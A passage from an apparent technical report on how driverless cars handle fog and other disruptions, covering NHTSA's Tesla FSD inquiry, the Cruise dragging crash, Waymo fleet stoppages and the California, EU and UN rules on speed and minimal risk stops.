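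The same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 cars. It concerns nine crashes, including the fatal one in Arizona and another that caused an injury, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. An Engineering Analysis is normally the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, and usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. If it takes the full 18 months, NHTSA would decide around September 2027.

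The inquiry does not cover the unsupervised software in Tesla's driverless taxis, but its findings are relevant to cars without a driver. Newsday (2026) notes that the upgrade came as Tesla was preparing a model with no steering wheel or pedals. An occupant of such a car could not brake or steer in response to even a timely warning, so the software would have to slow the car.

### An update, and crashes that may be missing

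Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Companies need to report only crashes they know about, so the delay alone does not prove that Tesla broke the rules. Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. It did not say that the update would have prevented those three, or suggest that it would have made any difference in the other six.

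On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that a way of processing camera data called direct photon counting eliminated the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency's concern covers both the original warning software and its later versions.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Senator Markey's office says a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that transmits the data, in which case Tesla's automatic reporting system receives nothing.

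### The request of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. The fourth concerns a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had provided during the first inquiry. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of driving with cameras alone. The agency asked for every internal message about why Tesla wrote the document, along with the supporting reports and test records. The document is not public, and its title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers found or whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

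Other requests by NHTSA may be more useful for judging the system. It asked for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which could be used to calculate a safe speed for each condition. It also asked for details of changes Tesla had made to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and asked whether these changes had caused the system to miss more real hazards.

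In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. False alarms are less annoying without a chime, but a driver who is looking away may miss a real warning. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons for the change and for any tests of the effect on drivers. It also listed public statements that might lead drivers to expect too much, such as Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asked whether they were accurate.

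Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, including those on the radar document and the individual crashes. Answers on the detection distances and the change to the alert were still due on 12 August.

In early December 2026 the inquiry still appeared to be open, with no recall announced and no public version of Tesla's answers. The public may never see those answers in full. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier reply, so no public version of that reply exists.

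### The Cruise car that moved again

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman, and a driverless Cruise car then struck and dragged her. It was dark, with some street lighting, but the Cruise car had begun tracking her more than 38 seconds before it hit her, so poor visibility did not cause the crash.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the investigation that Cruise commissioned to explain why the car moved again after stopping. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the area in front of the bumper, so the software had a poor estimate of where the pedestrian was at impact. This helps to explain why it mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled over. An error in the map also contributed to the decision to move.

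The car had stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her and set off again almost at once. About two seconds later, a front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated this as a loss of traction and eventually entered a degraded mode, which brought the car gradually to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without the wheel slip, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a trapped person.

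Remote staff connected to the car about three seconds after it first stopped, and within five seconds of the impact. They saw the woman land on the bonnet and saw that the car was already pulling over. If the car had waited ten seconds before moving again, someone could have told it to stay where it was. The speed limit on that street was 25 mph, so a short wait would have added little risk of being hit from behind.

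Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if it blocks traffic. He also argues that the car should not move until it has located every pedestrian and cyclist nearby, including anyone underneath it. This rule is sensible on a city street, but on a foggy motorway it could leave the car standing in a fast lane, with remote staff who can see only what its cameras show. Even there, moving the car blindly is hard to justify if it may have hit a person. It should use its hazard lights and call the emergency services while it waits.

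Investigators hired by Cruise found no hardware or software failure. The car pulled over as designed, but its software had misclassified the collision. Fog could cause a similar mistake, because the software may be unable to identify whether the car hit a barrier, an animal or a person.

### Causes without rates

The Tempe investigation shows how much can be established when a company hands over its data and an independent agency publishes the results. The NTSB could trace each classification and then consider what would have happened with an attentive driver, different software or the factory brakes. Less evidence is public in the other two cases. NHTSA has published summaries of its findings about Tesla, but not the underlying data. Cruise's investigation is partly redacted, and Koopman advises reading it as the most favourable account the company could give.

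Early crash reports can leave out the most important fact. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian, although more than 100 people at the company knew by the next morning. Cruise reported the dragging a month after the crash, when California had already suspended its permits. It also recalled 950 cars. Anyone using the early reports to count types of crash would have recorded this one as an ordinary collision with a pedestrian.

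An investigation also has to decide which of several causes to emphasise. Cruise's investigators pointed out that the crash would not have happened without the driver who hit the woman first. Koopman accepts this as narrowly true but replies that an automated car must be able to cope with other people's mistakes. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB's finding about the distracted safety driver and the finding that the software could not follow a woman crossing a road are both correct. Which matters more depends on whether the aim is to supervise test drivers better or to build a car that needs no driver.

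These investigations don't give a collision rate, because investigators start from crashes and do not count the times the same system avoided one. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. One death in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. Even that range is misleading, because nobody would have singled out this route if the crash had happened elsewhere. A more useful figure would be the share of nighttime encounters with people crossing outside a crosswalk that ended in a collision. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, but the NTSB does not report how many times.

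The same problem applies to Tesla's nine crashes. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather or light. The figures start in July 2024, so they also leave out the months around the fatal crash in Arizona.

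## Records and incidents of cars stopping in traffic

If a driverless car stops in a live lane and nothing hits it, investigators have no crash to reconstruct, so evidence about the stop comes from witnesses, company statements and, since 2025, reports that California requires from robotaxi companies. The incidents below all happened in the United States and involved cars with an automated driving system and nobody at the wheel.

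### Five cars in the fog

Shortly before 6 am on 11 April 2023, five Waymo cars stopped in dense fog on San Aleso Avenue, a residential street in south-west San Francisco. Four stood in one lane and the fifth straddled the centre of the road, according to InsideEVs' *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog*. A resident, Gene Valla, flashed his headlights at them, then got out and found nobody inside. He backed out of the intersection and drove round the block to reach his house. Valla estimated that at least six minutes passed before the first car moved, according to Autobody News' *Self-Driving Fleet Causes Traffic Disruption on Foggy Morning in SF*.

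Accounts differ on how badly the cars obstructed the street. Jalopnik's *Waymo Cars Don't Work In Heavy Fog* calls the street impassable, but Autobody News reports that another driver eased past. In Reuters' *Waymo vehicles pull over in California due to fog* (2023), Waymo says that the cars briefly pulled over to the side of the road, impeded some traffic and left as the fog began to clear. This account fits the four cars better than the fifth.

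The cars had evidently recognised the fog, so their degradation detection worked, but they responded badly. Waymo told Reuters that it planned software updates to "improve our fog and parking performance". These are separate problems, because stopping too readily in fog causes needless stops, whereas parking badly leaves the car in the way. The five cars would have caused little trouble if they had spent the six minutes lined up at the kerb.

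The obstruction was worse because there were five cars. They all met the same fog, presumably with much the same software, and stopped close together. A minimal risk manoeuvre that works well for one car may not work for five, because the first cars to stop take up the space beside the kerb.

Whether the cars needed to stop depends on how thick the fog was, and neither Waymo's statement nor the news reports give a measurement. With the half-second reaction time and firm braking used earlier, a car needs about 16 m to stop from 40 km/h (25 mph), the usual limit on residential streets in California. In the simple lidar model behind the earlier speed table, the detection range falls to 16 m only when the optical range is about 19 m. The cars could have driven at the limit in thinner fog and more slowly in thicker fog. The model leaves out backscatter and dark clothing, so a real car would have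 to slow down in thinner fog than the model predicts. Still, it suggests that the cars could have kept driving slowly instead of stopping, unless the fog was extraordinarily thick.

At least two people drove in the same fog that morning, one past the stopped cars and one round the block. By the standard that Stanford CIS proposed, stopping may have been the best these cars could do, but a working system should have done better. The human drivers may also have been taking a risk, since someone easing past five stopped cars in fog can't see far either.

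### A storm in Austin

Tandon and colleagues list another case, in Austin, where several Waymo cars pulled over during severe weather. The cars partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and limited how far ahead human drivers could see. Police officers moved the cars.

The date of the incident is uncertain. Tandon and colleagues put it in 2024 but cite a 2025 report by the local broadcaster KXAN. Broadcasters usually cover a storm within a day or so, which makes 2025 more likely.

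The cause is uncertain too. Tandon and colleagues describe the stops as the cars' safety response to bad weather, which could mean that rain had impaired the sensors. But they also recommend better parking during "weather-related service pauses", in which a company tells its whole fleet to stop. In that case the sensors might have been working well. The remedy depends on the cause, since better sensors would not prevent a stop that the company ordered.

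FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road* describes what seems to be a separate incident, in which a single car stalled at a patch of water on North Lamar. Other drivers had to steer round the car.

### When remote staff fell behind

The best-documented mass stop happened during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 and had little to do with visibility. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and Waymo's cars sent more requests to confirm dead traffic signals than remote staff could promptly answer. Waymo (2026) described the build-up of these delays in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxis to carry passengers.

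The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for a few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to rise well above the usual number, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

The surge began around sunset. Cameras may have had more trouble interpreting dead signals on unlit streets than in daylight, which would have led to more requests. Waymo does not mention this possibility, and the traffic may instead have become heavier by then.

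Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 120 requests a minute, most get an answer almost at once. If they send 160, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than four minutes to reach the front. If the cars then go back to 120 a minute, the assistants need another half hour to clear the backlog.

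Real queues can be worse, because a stopped car blocks others, which may then request help too. Soon after the power cut, Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports the idea of a backlog but does not indicate that cars rejected advice.

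Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppage events, defined as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance. That is an average of nearly two per car and at least 53 hours stopped in total. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, at most 63, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

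Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some cars stopped before an intersection, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. A two-minute stop can therefore range from a nuisance to a hazard, depending on where the car stops, and the total of 1,593 does not distinguish between nuisances and hazards.

Waymo cautioned that not every stop in the count happened at a dark signal. Some cars were stuck in congestion, waiting behind another stationary vehicle or reacting to erratic drivers. Without an expert review of each stop, Waymo also cannot be sure that the car needed the help it received. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had been at one of them, there would have been fewer than 23 stops per 100 crossings, so the real rate must be lower.

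These caveats are reasonable, but Waymo could have reduced the uncertainty by publishing the number of stops in the same area on an ordinary Saturday. The difference between the two days would give a rough idea of how many stops the power cut caused. A CPUC judge had also asked how long the stops lasted and whether the cars were carrying passengers. In reply, Waymo described its general procedures for passengers and gave no durations.

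Waymo has since introduced a system that alerts its staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a district as having lost power, so that cars there need less confirmation. The second change is probably more valuable because it addresses the cause of the queue. Waymo's fog map could warn cars in a similar way, but a car warned of fog would still have to detect whether the lane is clear, whereas a warning about a dead signal gives it almost all the information it needs.

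The power cut is also relevant to how the cars should be classified. Smith argues that a system that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4. He wrote that he did not know what Waymo's cars did while they waited. According to Waymo's filing, some cars remained stationary at intersections until staff replied. About two months after the power cut, Waymo told Senator Markey that a car that gets no timely answer drives on to find a place to pull over. Either the design had changed or the answer to the senator did not cover this situation.

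### Floodwater and a foggy holiday

Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on the morning of 18 November 2026. At about 10:20 am, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole at Oak and Cole Streets and blocked one of the few passable lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also mentions reports of several other stalled Waymo cars on Oak Street. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not navigate the flooded streets.

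Waymo paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and already reduced its fleet. The smaller fleet probably kept the number of stranded cars down, but the pause came about 40 minutes after the car on Oak Street stopped.

Waymo acted earlier before the next storm. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, announced on a Sunday night that the company had agreed to stop its service on Monday 23 November (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 am and had no fixed end (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Pausing early prevents both stranded cars and late detection of obstacles, but it leaves people without a ride when the weather is at its worst.

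Floodwater differs from fog in that a car may detect the water from far away and still not know how deep it is, but the company faces the same choice between boldness and caution. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because their software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Later that month, flash floods hit Atlanta, and a Waymo car carrying a videographer for the local newspaper got stuck three times. The newspaper, AJC (2026), reported that her usual 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. Waymo said that it had added flooding measures with the recall, but that the storm had come too fast for an official warning. The recall may have made the cars more hesitant, but the newspaper's account doesn't establish this.

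On 4 July 2026, dense fog hid most of the fireworks at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, and several Waymo cars stopped working in the traffic jam afterwards, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*. Waymo said that crowds, congestion and unplanned road closures had disrupted the service, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Some cars then used up their batteries while idling, and crews had to tow them away. That part of the explanation is credible because a towing crew can easily confirm a flat battery. Fog could have contributed to some of the other stops, but neither report says that it did.

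### What counts as a stoppage event in California

When the five cars stopped in the fog in 2023, a spokesperson for San Francisco's transport agency complained to the press that no regulator required data about driverless cars obstructing traffic. The city relied on incidents that people happened to report. According to ABC7 News' *2 Waymo self-driving cars stall at SF Pride Parade street closures*, the agency counted almost three times as many incidents for Waymo and Cruise combined in March and April 2023 as in the previous two months.

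That increase does not show that the cars were getting worse. Driverless mileage in passenger service rose from about 138,000 miles in the winter of 2022–23 to 672,000 the following summer, according to CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Mileage grew nearly fivefold in half a year, so incidents would have risen quickly even if the cars had not changed. Residents may also have become more inclined to report them.

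The decision created the first regular record of such stops. CPUC staff had originally proposed that companies report every time a car reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the cars that somebody had to fetch, arguing that many other stops were harmless. San Francisco suggested that even a list of every request for remote assistance could be useful. The CPUC settled on something in between, with three conditions for a stoppage event:

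1. The car has stopped.
2. It cannot proceed without outside assistance, whether from remote staff or from someone on the spot.
3. The stop lasts for a minimum time.

A stop lasts from when the car comes to rest until it moves again, even if it first stopped for an ordinary reason such as a red light. Waiting at a light, giving way and picking up passengers don't count in themselves. The minimum time is two minutes for reports on individual stops and 30 seconds for fleet-wide monthly totals. The requirement covers passenger service, including time spent waiting for the next customer.

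For each stop of two minutes or more, the company must report when and where it began, and when and how it ended. The report also records whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a bicycle lane, a crosswalk, an intersection, public transport or emergency workers. If staff travelled to the car, the company must add when they set off and arrived. With these details, readers could tell a car waiting at the kerb from one in the middle of an intersection.

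The CPUC wanted the data to help it monitor what causes stops, but its list of required details does not include the cause, weather or visibility. The list is a minimum, so staff could add those items.

The definition could also miss stops caused by fog. In April 2023, the five cars waited until the fog cleared and then drove away. If they did so without help, their stop would not meet the second condition, regardless of its length or location. A car that waits in the lane for better weather might therefore not count, even though one that asks remote staff whether it may continue would. Making any unplanned stop in a live lane reportable, however it ends, would close this gap.

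Companies have used the new reporting form since January 2025, but the public sees only part of the data. By August 2026, CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* listed Waymo's reports up to June 2026, with some fields redacted because Waymo claims they are confidential. The CPUC describes these claims as under review, as it does claims in a report covering March to May 2022. When Waymo released its figures for the power cut, it said it was keeping its confidentiality claim over fleet stoppage data in the quarterly reports. Outsiders therefore do not know the rate of stops per trip or whether it is rising or falling.

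Waymo may have commercial reasons to keep the data secret, since competitors could use it to learn where Waymo's cars perform poorly. That is a better reason to withhold exact locations than to withhold a citywide rate.

### Ambulances, collisions from behind and passengers

The most serious complaint about stopped cars is that they delay emergency crews. A Waymo car blocked an ambulance near the Austin mass shooting of 1 March 2026. The car had been picking up a passenger, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), and Waymo and emergency officials confirmed the obstruction. Natario's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (2026) reports that the car blocked the road for more than a minute and that the ambulance turned round.

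Poor visibility played no known part in this stop. If it lasted less than two minutes, California's rules would not have required an individual report on it. That threshold is sensible for congestion, but two minutes is too long to delay an ambulance. A better rule would require a report whenever a car blocks emergency workers, however briefly.

Cars in a line can also block one another. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, has described lines of driverless cars in which the first cannot determine what to do and the rest "turn into paperweights". KQED quotes him in *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), its report on a March 2026 hearing. Fog could have the same effect because every car in the line would face the same difficulty, and a fire engine might then meet several stopped cars in a narrow street.

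Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved by hand during the power cut, a small number compared with the 1,593 stops. That count leaves out any crews who took another route or waited, and Waymo declined to speculate about how else its cars had affected emergency workers. Smith argues that emergency workers in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the companies by spending time on cars that the companies should be able to move themselves.

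A stopped car can also cause a collision from behind, and fog makes this more likely. A human driver who can see 50 m, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop before hitting a stationary car from about 62 km/h (38 mph). Almost everyone on a residential street could stop in time, and none of the reports of the 2023 fog stop mentions a collision. At 65 mph on a freeway, the same driver could not stop in time and would have to swerve. Hazard lights help if they are visible from further away than the car itself.

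Crash data provide only weak evidence of this risk. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often than human drivers' cars, though the difference was smaller than for most other types of crash. Unexpected stops could partly explain this, but the data don't separate them from ordinary braking in traffic. The lower rate of being hit from behind may also be due to chance.

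The usual harm to passengers is delay. On the day of the San Francisco floods, one rider spent an hour and a half in a Waymo car that pulled over about ten times. He wrote that he could no longer reach the company's support staff and guessed that too many people were calling. If he was right, the November storm overloaded the staff who help passengers, much as the power cut had overloaded the staff who help the cars.

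Waymo advises passengers in a stopped car to stay seated with their seat belts on, but lets them get out if they judge it best. This is sound advice in a city, where help is close and a passenger who gets out can walk to the pavement. On a foggy freeway, someone who stays in the car may be hit from behind, and someone who leaves must walk past drivers who can't see them. Waymo's staff contact passengers when the software detects that a trip has been interrupted, but a passenger there needs to reach a person quickly, and the support line may be busiest then.

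### What the cities want and how Waymo replies

City officials complain more about how the cars behave when something unusual affects a whole district than about any single stop. After the Fourth of July, Lurie wrote to California's transport secretary that "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He described cars that had stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. More than 30 had been stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks. Lurie wants companies to prove that they can handle large crowds and changing traffic before they deploy their cars, but the city cannot require this because the state regulates driverless cars.

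Texas Tribune (2026) reports a wider set of complaints in Austin, including that cars ignored police officers and passed school buses illegally. Trying to prevent blocked streets simply by making the cars more likely to move could worsen these failures to stop.

Waymo usually responds by pointing to the scale of the disruption and to what went well. It told KQED that it had successfully supported other major events, including football World Cup matches. After the power cut, it emphasised that 7,000 traffic signals had gone dark, and told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules under discussion. It also said that its cars had recognised dead signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already identified improvements.

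Outside experts were less satisfied. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman calls the power cut a warning shot and says an earthquake would have been a real problem. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

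The later incidents support the experts more than Waymo. The company's remedy for the power cut deals with dead traffic signals, but by November 2026 its cars had also blocked traffic because of crowds, flat batteries and floodwater. A company that fixes each cause only after it occurs will keep meeting new ones. Different causes can lead to the same problems, such as many cars stopping at once, too few people to answer them and slow removal from the road. Preparing for those problems would help in the next thick fog even if nobody had foreseen the details. Some politicians want to improve how stopped cars are removed, and KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* describes a federal bill that would hold companies accountable for hotlines and training for emergency workers.

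Waymo has a point about proportion, because its cars make tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California and human drivers also block junctions in a power cut. A fair comparison would measure the delay that driverless and human-driven cars each cause per mile in the same conditions, and Waymo could supply the figures for its own cars.

### How many stops poor visibility explains

The table lists the reported cause of each incident in which several cars stopped, or one car stopped repeatedly.

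| Incident | Cars that stopped | Reported cause | Link to poor visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 11 April 2023 | 5 | Dense fog | Direct |
| Austin storm, probably 2025 | Several | Severe weather | Possible |
| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Up to 829, in 1,593 stops | Dead traffic signals, slow remote answers, congestion | None reported |
| Atlanta, May 2026 | At least 1, three times | Flooding | None reported |
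| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Dozens | Crowds, road closures, flat batteries | Foggy night, but no reported link |
| San Francisco, 18 November 2026 | Several | Flooding | None reported |

Only the five stops of April 2023 can be tied firmly to poor visibility. Waymo's software updates may have made such stops rare, but fog stops are also easy to miss. The 2023 incident lasted minutes, happened before 6 am on a residential street, and became known because a resident got out of his car and spoke to a newspaper. A single car waiting at the kerb for the fog to lift would be unlikely to make the news.

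An analyst could settle much of this from California's reports without a new weather field, because they give the time and position of each stop of two minutes or more. The analyst could look up the visibility at the nearest weather station for each stop. If 1% of a fleet's miles were in fog but 3% of its stops were, the cars would be stopping about three times as often per mile in fog as in other weather. The analyst would also need mileage by time and district, and would misclassify some stops because San Francisco's fog is patchy and the station may be a few kilometres away. The CPUC's staff receive the full reports and could start on this now, although they would miss any car that waited for the fog to clear and drove on without help.

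## Rules and operating limits for driving and stopping

Most laws on automated driving require a safe speed and a safe stop, but let the manufacturer decide how thick the fog must be before a car slows down or stops. The rules below cover automated driving systems, though UN Regulation 157 still relies on a person in the driver's seat to take over.

### Speed and detection range

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) ties speed to sensing more directly than the other rules. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The manufacturer declares a top speed for ideal conditions, but the system must set a maximum speed that suits its sensors and the current conditions. It must also continuously check its detection range, allowing for sensor wear over the car's life.

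The regulation treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 148 m to stop from 130 km/h. If fog cuts its detection range to 48 m, as in the earlier example with an optical range of 100 m, it can stop in time only at about 70 km/h or less.

Bad weather is one of the events that prompt the system to ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The request is a weak protection in fog, because a driver who was just using the car's screen has to start driving when visibility is at its worst.

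The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers cars with no driver. It requires the system to drive at "safe speeds" and respond to the weather, for instance by slowing down in rain or snow. The system must also recognise the limits of its operational design domain, including fog, mist and light intensity. But the manufacturer sets those limits, and the performance requirements contain no formula that links speed to detection range.

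The system must also obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in. Germany's road code limits drivers to 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 m, and requires them to be able to stop within the distance they can see. In the earlier lidar example, a car in fog with an optical range of 50 m could stop in time from at most 60 km/h, so the German limit leaves some margin. However, the limit was written for human eyesight, and a car whose sensors can detect a dark coat only within 20 m would have to drive more slowly.

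European rules still limit most driverless models to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted that limit in March 2026 for automated valet parking only, and added stricter requirements for it. The manufacturer must specify the smallest road user the parking system can detect, a safety distance, and a maximum speed of no more than 30 km/h. A similar rule for driving on foggy streets would require a company to state the highest speed at which its car can still stop for a child in dark clothes.

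### Where the car may stop, and when it may move again

UN Regulation 157 lists the hard shoulder, the roadside, the slowest lane and the car's own lane among the possible stopping areas, so a stop in a live lane can be lawful.

Under the European rules, a car that reaches the limits of its domain must stop in "the safest possible place", taking into account the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² during this stop unless something has failed badly, though it may brake harder to avoid a collision. At 4 m/s², a stop from 100 km/h takes about 7 seconds and 96 m. The rules don't specify how far the car may drive to find a better place.

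Once stopped, the car may leave only when its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. In fog, the car could stand in a lane for an hour. The rules make one exception, which lets an operator on board or elsewhere ask the car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, with the automated driving system still driving. At that speed the car can stop within about a metre, so even badly impaired sensors might be good enough. But it would take a minute to cover 100 m, which is a long time to be moving so slowly on a fast road.

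A remote operator can help only if the connection works. The European rules count connectivity problems among the critical situations a driverless system may face, and they require the system to handle all foreseeable critical situations by itself. The rules set no time limit for a remote operator to respond.

These rules might not have prevented a Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. After a crash, a car must aim to stop and then aim to reach a minimal risk condition, which is why the Cruise car was pulling over. The duty to give the highest priority to human life should override that second aim, but only if the software detects that someone is under the car.

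The European rules require better records than California's. Each car must record the time and position of every minimal risk manoeuvre and, where appropriate, the reason for it. The stoppage reports that California requires don't include the reason. EU and national law determine whether researchers can see the European records.

### Types of minimal risk manoeuvre

The standards body ISO (2024) classifies minimal risk manoeuvres in ISO 23793-1, a standard for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5.

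| Type | What the car does | Main difficulty in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Brakes without steering along the lane | It may leave the lane on a bend |
| 2. In-lane stop | Brakes while following the lane | It blocks the lane, and following traffic may see it late |
| 3. Road shoulder stop | Leaves the lane and stops on the shoulder | It must find the shoulder and check that it is empty |

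Stopping in a straight line relies least on the sensors, but it works only on fairly straight roads or at low speed. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that brakes in a straight line at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h stops about 0.6 m to the side of its original path along the lane. From 100 km/h, it stops about 9 m to the side, which is more than two lane widths.

The 2024 standard contains requirements and tests for the first two types only. ISO registered a separate project for the shoulder stop in August 2024. The standard also doesn't cover the decision to begin a manoeuvre because, according to ISO (2024), there are too many possible triggers and the industry hasn't agreed how to classify them. This is a large omission in fog, because a car that starts the manoeuvre too late may no longer be able to find the shoulder.

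In the invented motorway example used earlier, the better place to stop depends on how long the stop lasts. Standing in the lane carries an expected harm of 0.002 a minute, where 1 is the harm from hitting an obstacle. Pulling onto a shoulder right beside the car carries 0.006 in total, so the lane is better only for stops of less than three minutes. If the shoulder begins a kilometre further on and the drive there adds 0.004, the lane is better for stops of up to five minutes. In fog so thick that the drive adds 0.02, the lane is better for stops of up to 13 minutes.

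A car whose remote staff answer within a minute may do best to stop in its lane and wait for them. If the staff have no better view than the car's sensors, the stop will last until the fog lifts or somebody arrives, so driving farther to stop outside the lane is usually worth the risk.

### The newer UN rules, Britain, China and California

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of two legal texts, neither of which yet binds every country. The first, a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty, was sent to the treaty's members on 30 July. It is adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026), so it was still pending in December 2026. The second is a global technical regulation under a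 1998 treaty, to which the United States belongs. Each member is expected to start bringing it into national law, but may decline and give its reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the central duty of an automated driving system is to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on tests with a strict pass mark. A document to help authorities interpret the rules may follow in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global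 Technical Regulation* (2026).

SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, pointed out that the drafts would require manufacturers to report a failure to reach a minimal risk condition, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place. The drafts also didn't define an unsafe place. Under that wording, if a car stopped successfully in the fast lane of a foggy motorway, its manufacturer would not have had to report it unless something else happened.

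Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also takes careful and competent human drivers as its standard. The Highway Code helps define that standard by advising drivers in fog to be able to stop well within the distance they can see clearly. Under the Act, a licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey in cars with nobody in charge on board. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

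China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets companies decide much of the detail of when their cars drive and stop. Its 2018 deployment rules require a company to list the conditions, such as fog, in which its cars can't drive reliably, and to describe what the cars do in those conditions. The DMV began to overhaul these rules in 2025, and the newer wording may be stricter. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, when emergency officials mark out an area, the company must within two minutes direct its cars to leave or avoid it. A car that has stopped because it can't see may be unable to leave.

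| Rules | Speed in fog | Where the car may stop | How quickly | If remote contact fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (in force) | Must suit sensors and conditions | Several areas, including its own lane | Begins if the driver doesn't take over | The driver is the fallback |
| EU rules for driverless cars (in force) | "Safe", and within national traffic law | The safest possible place | Normally at 4 m/s² or less, with no deadline | The system must cope by itself |
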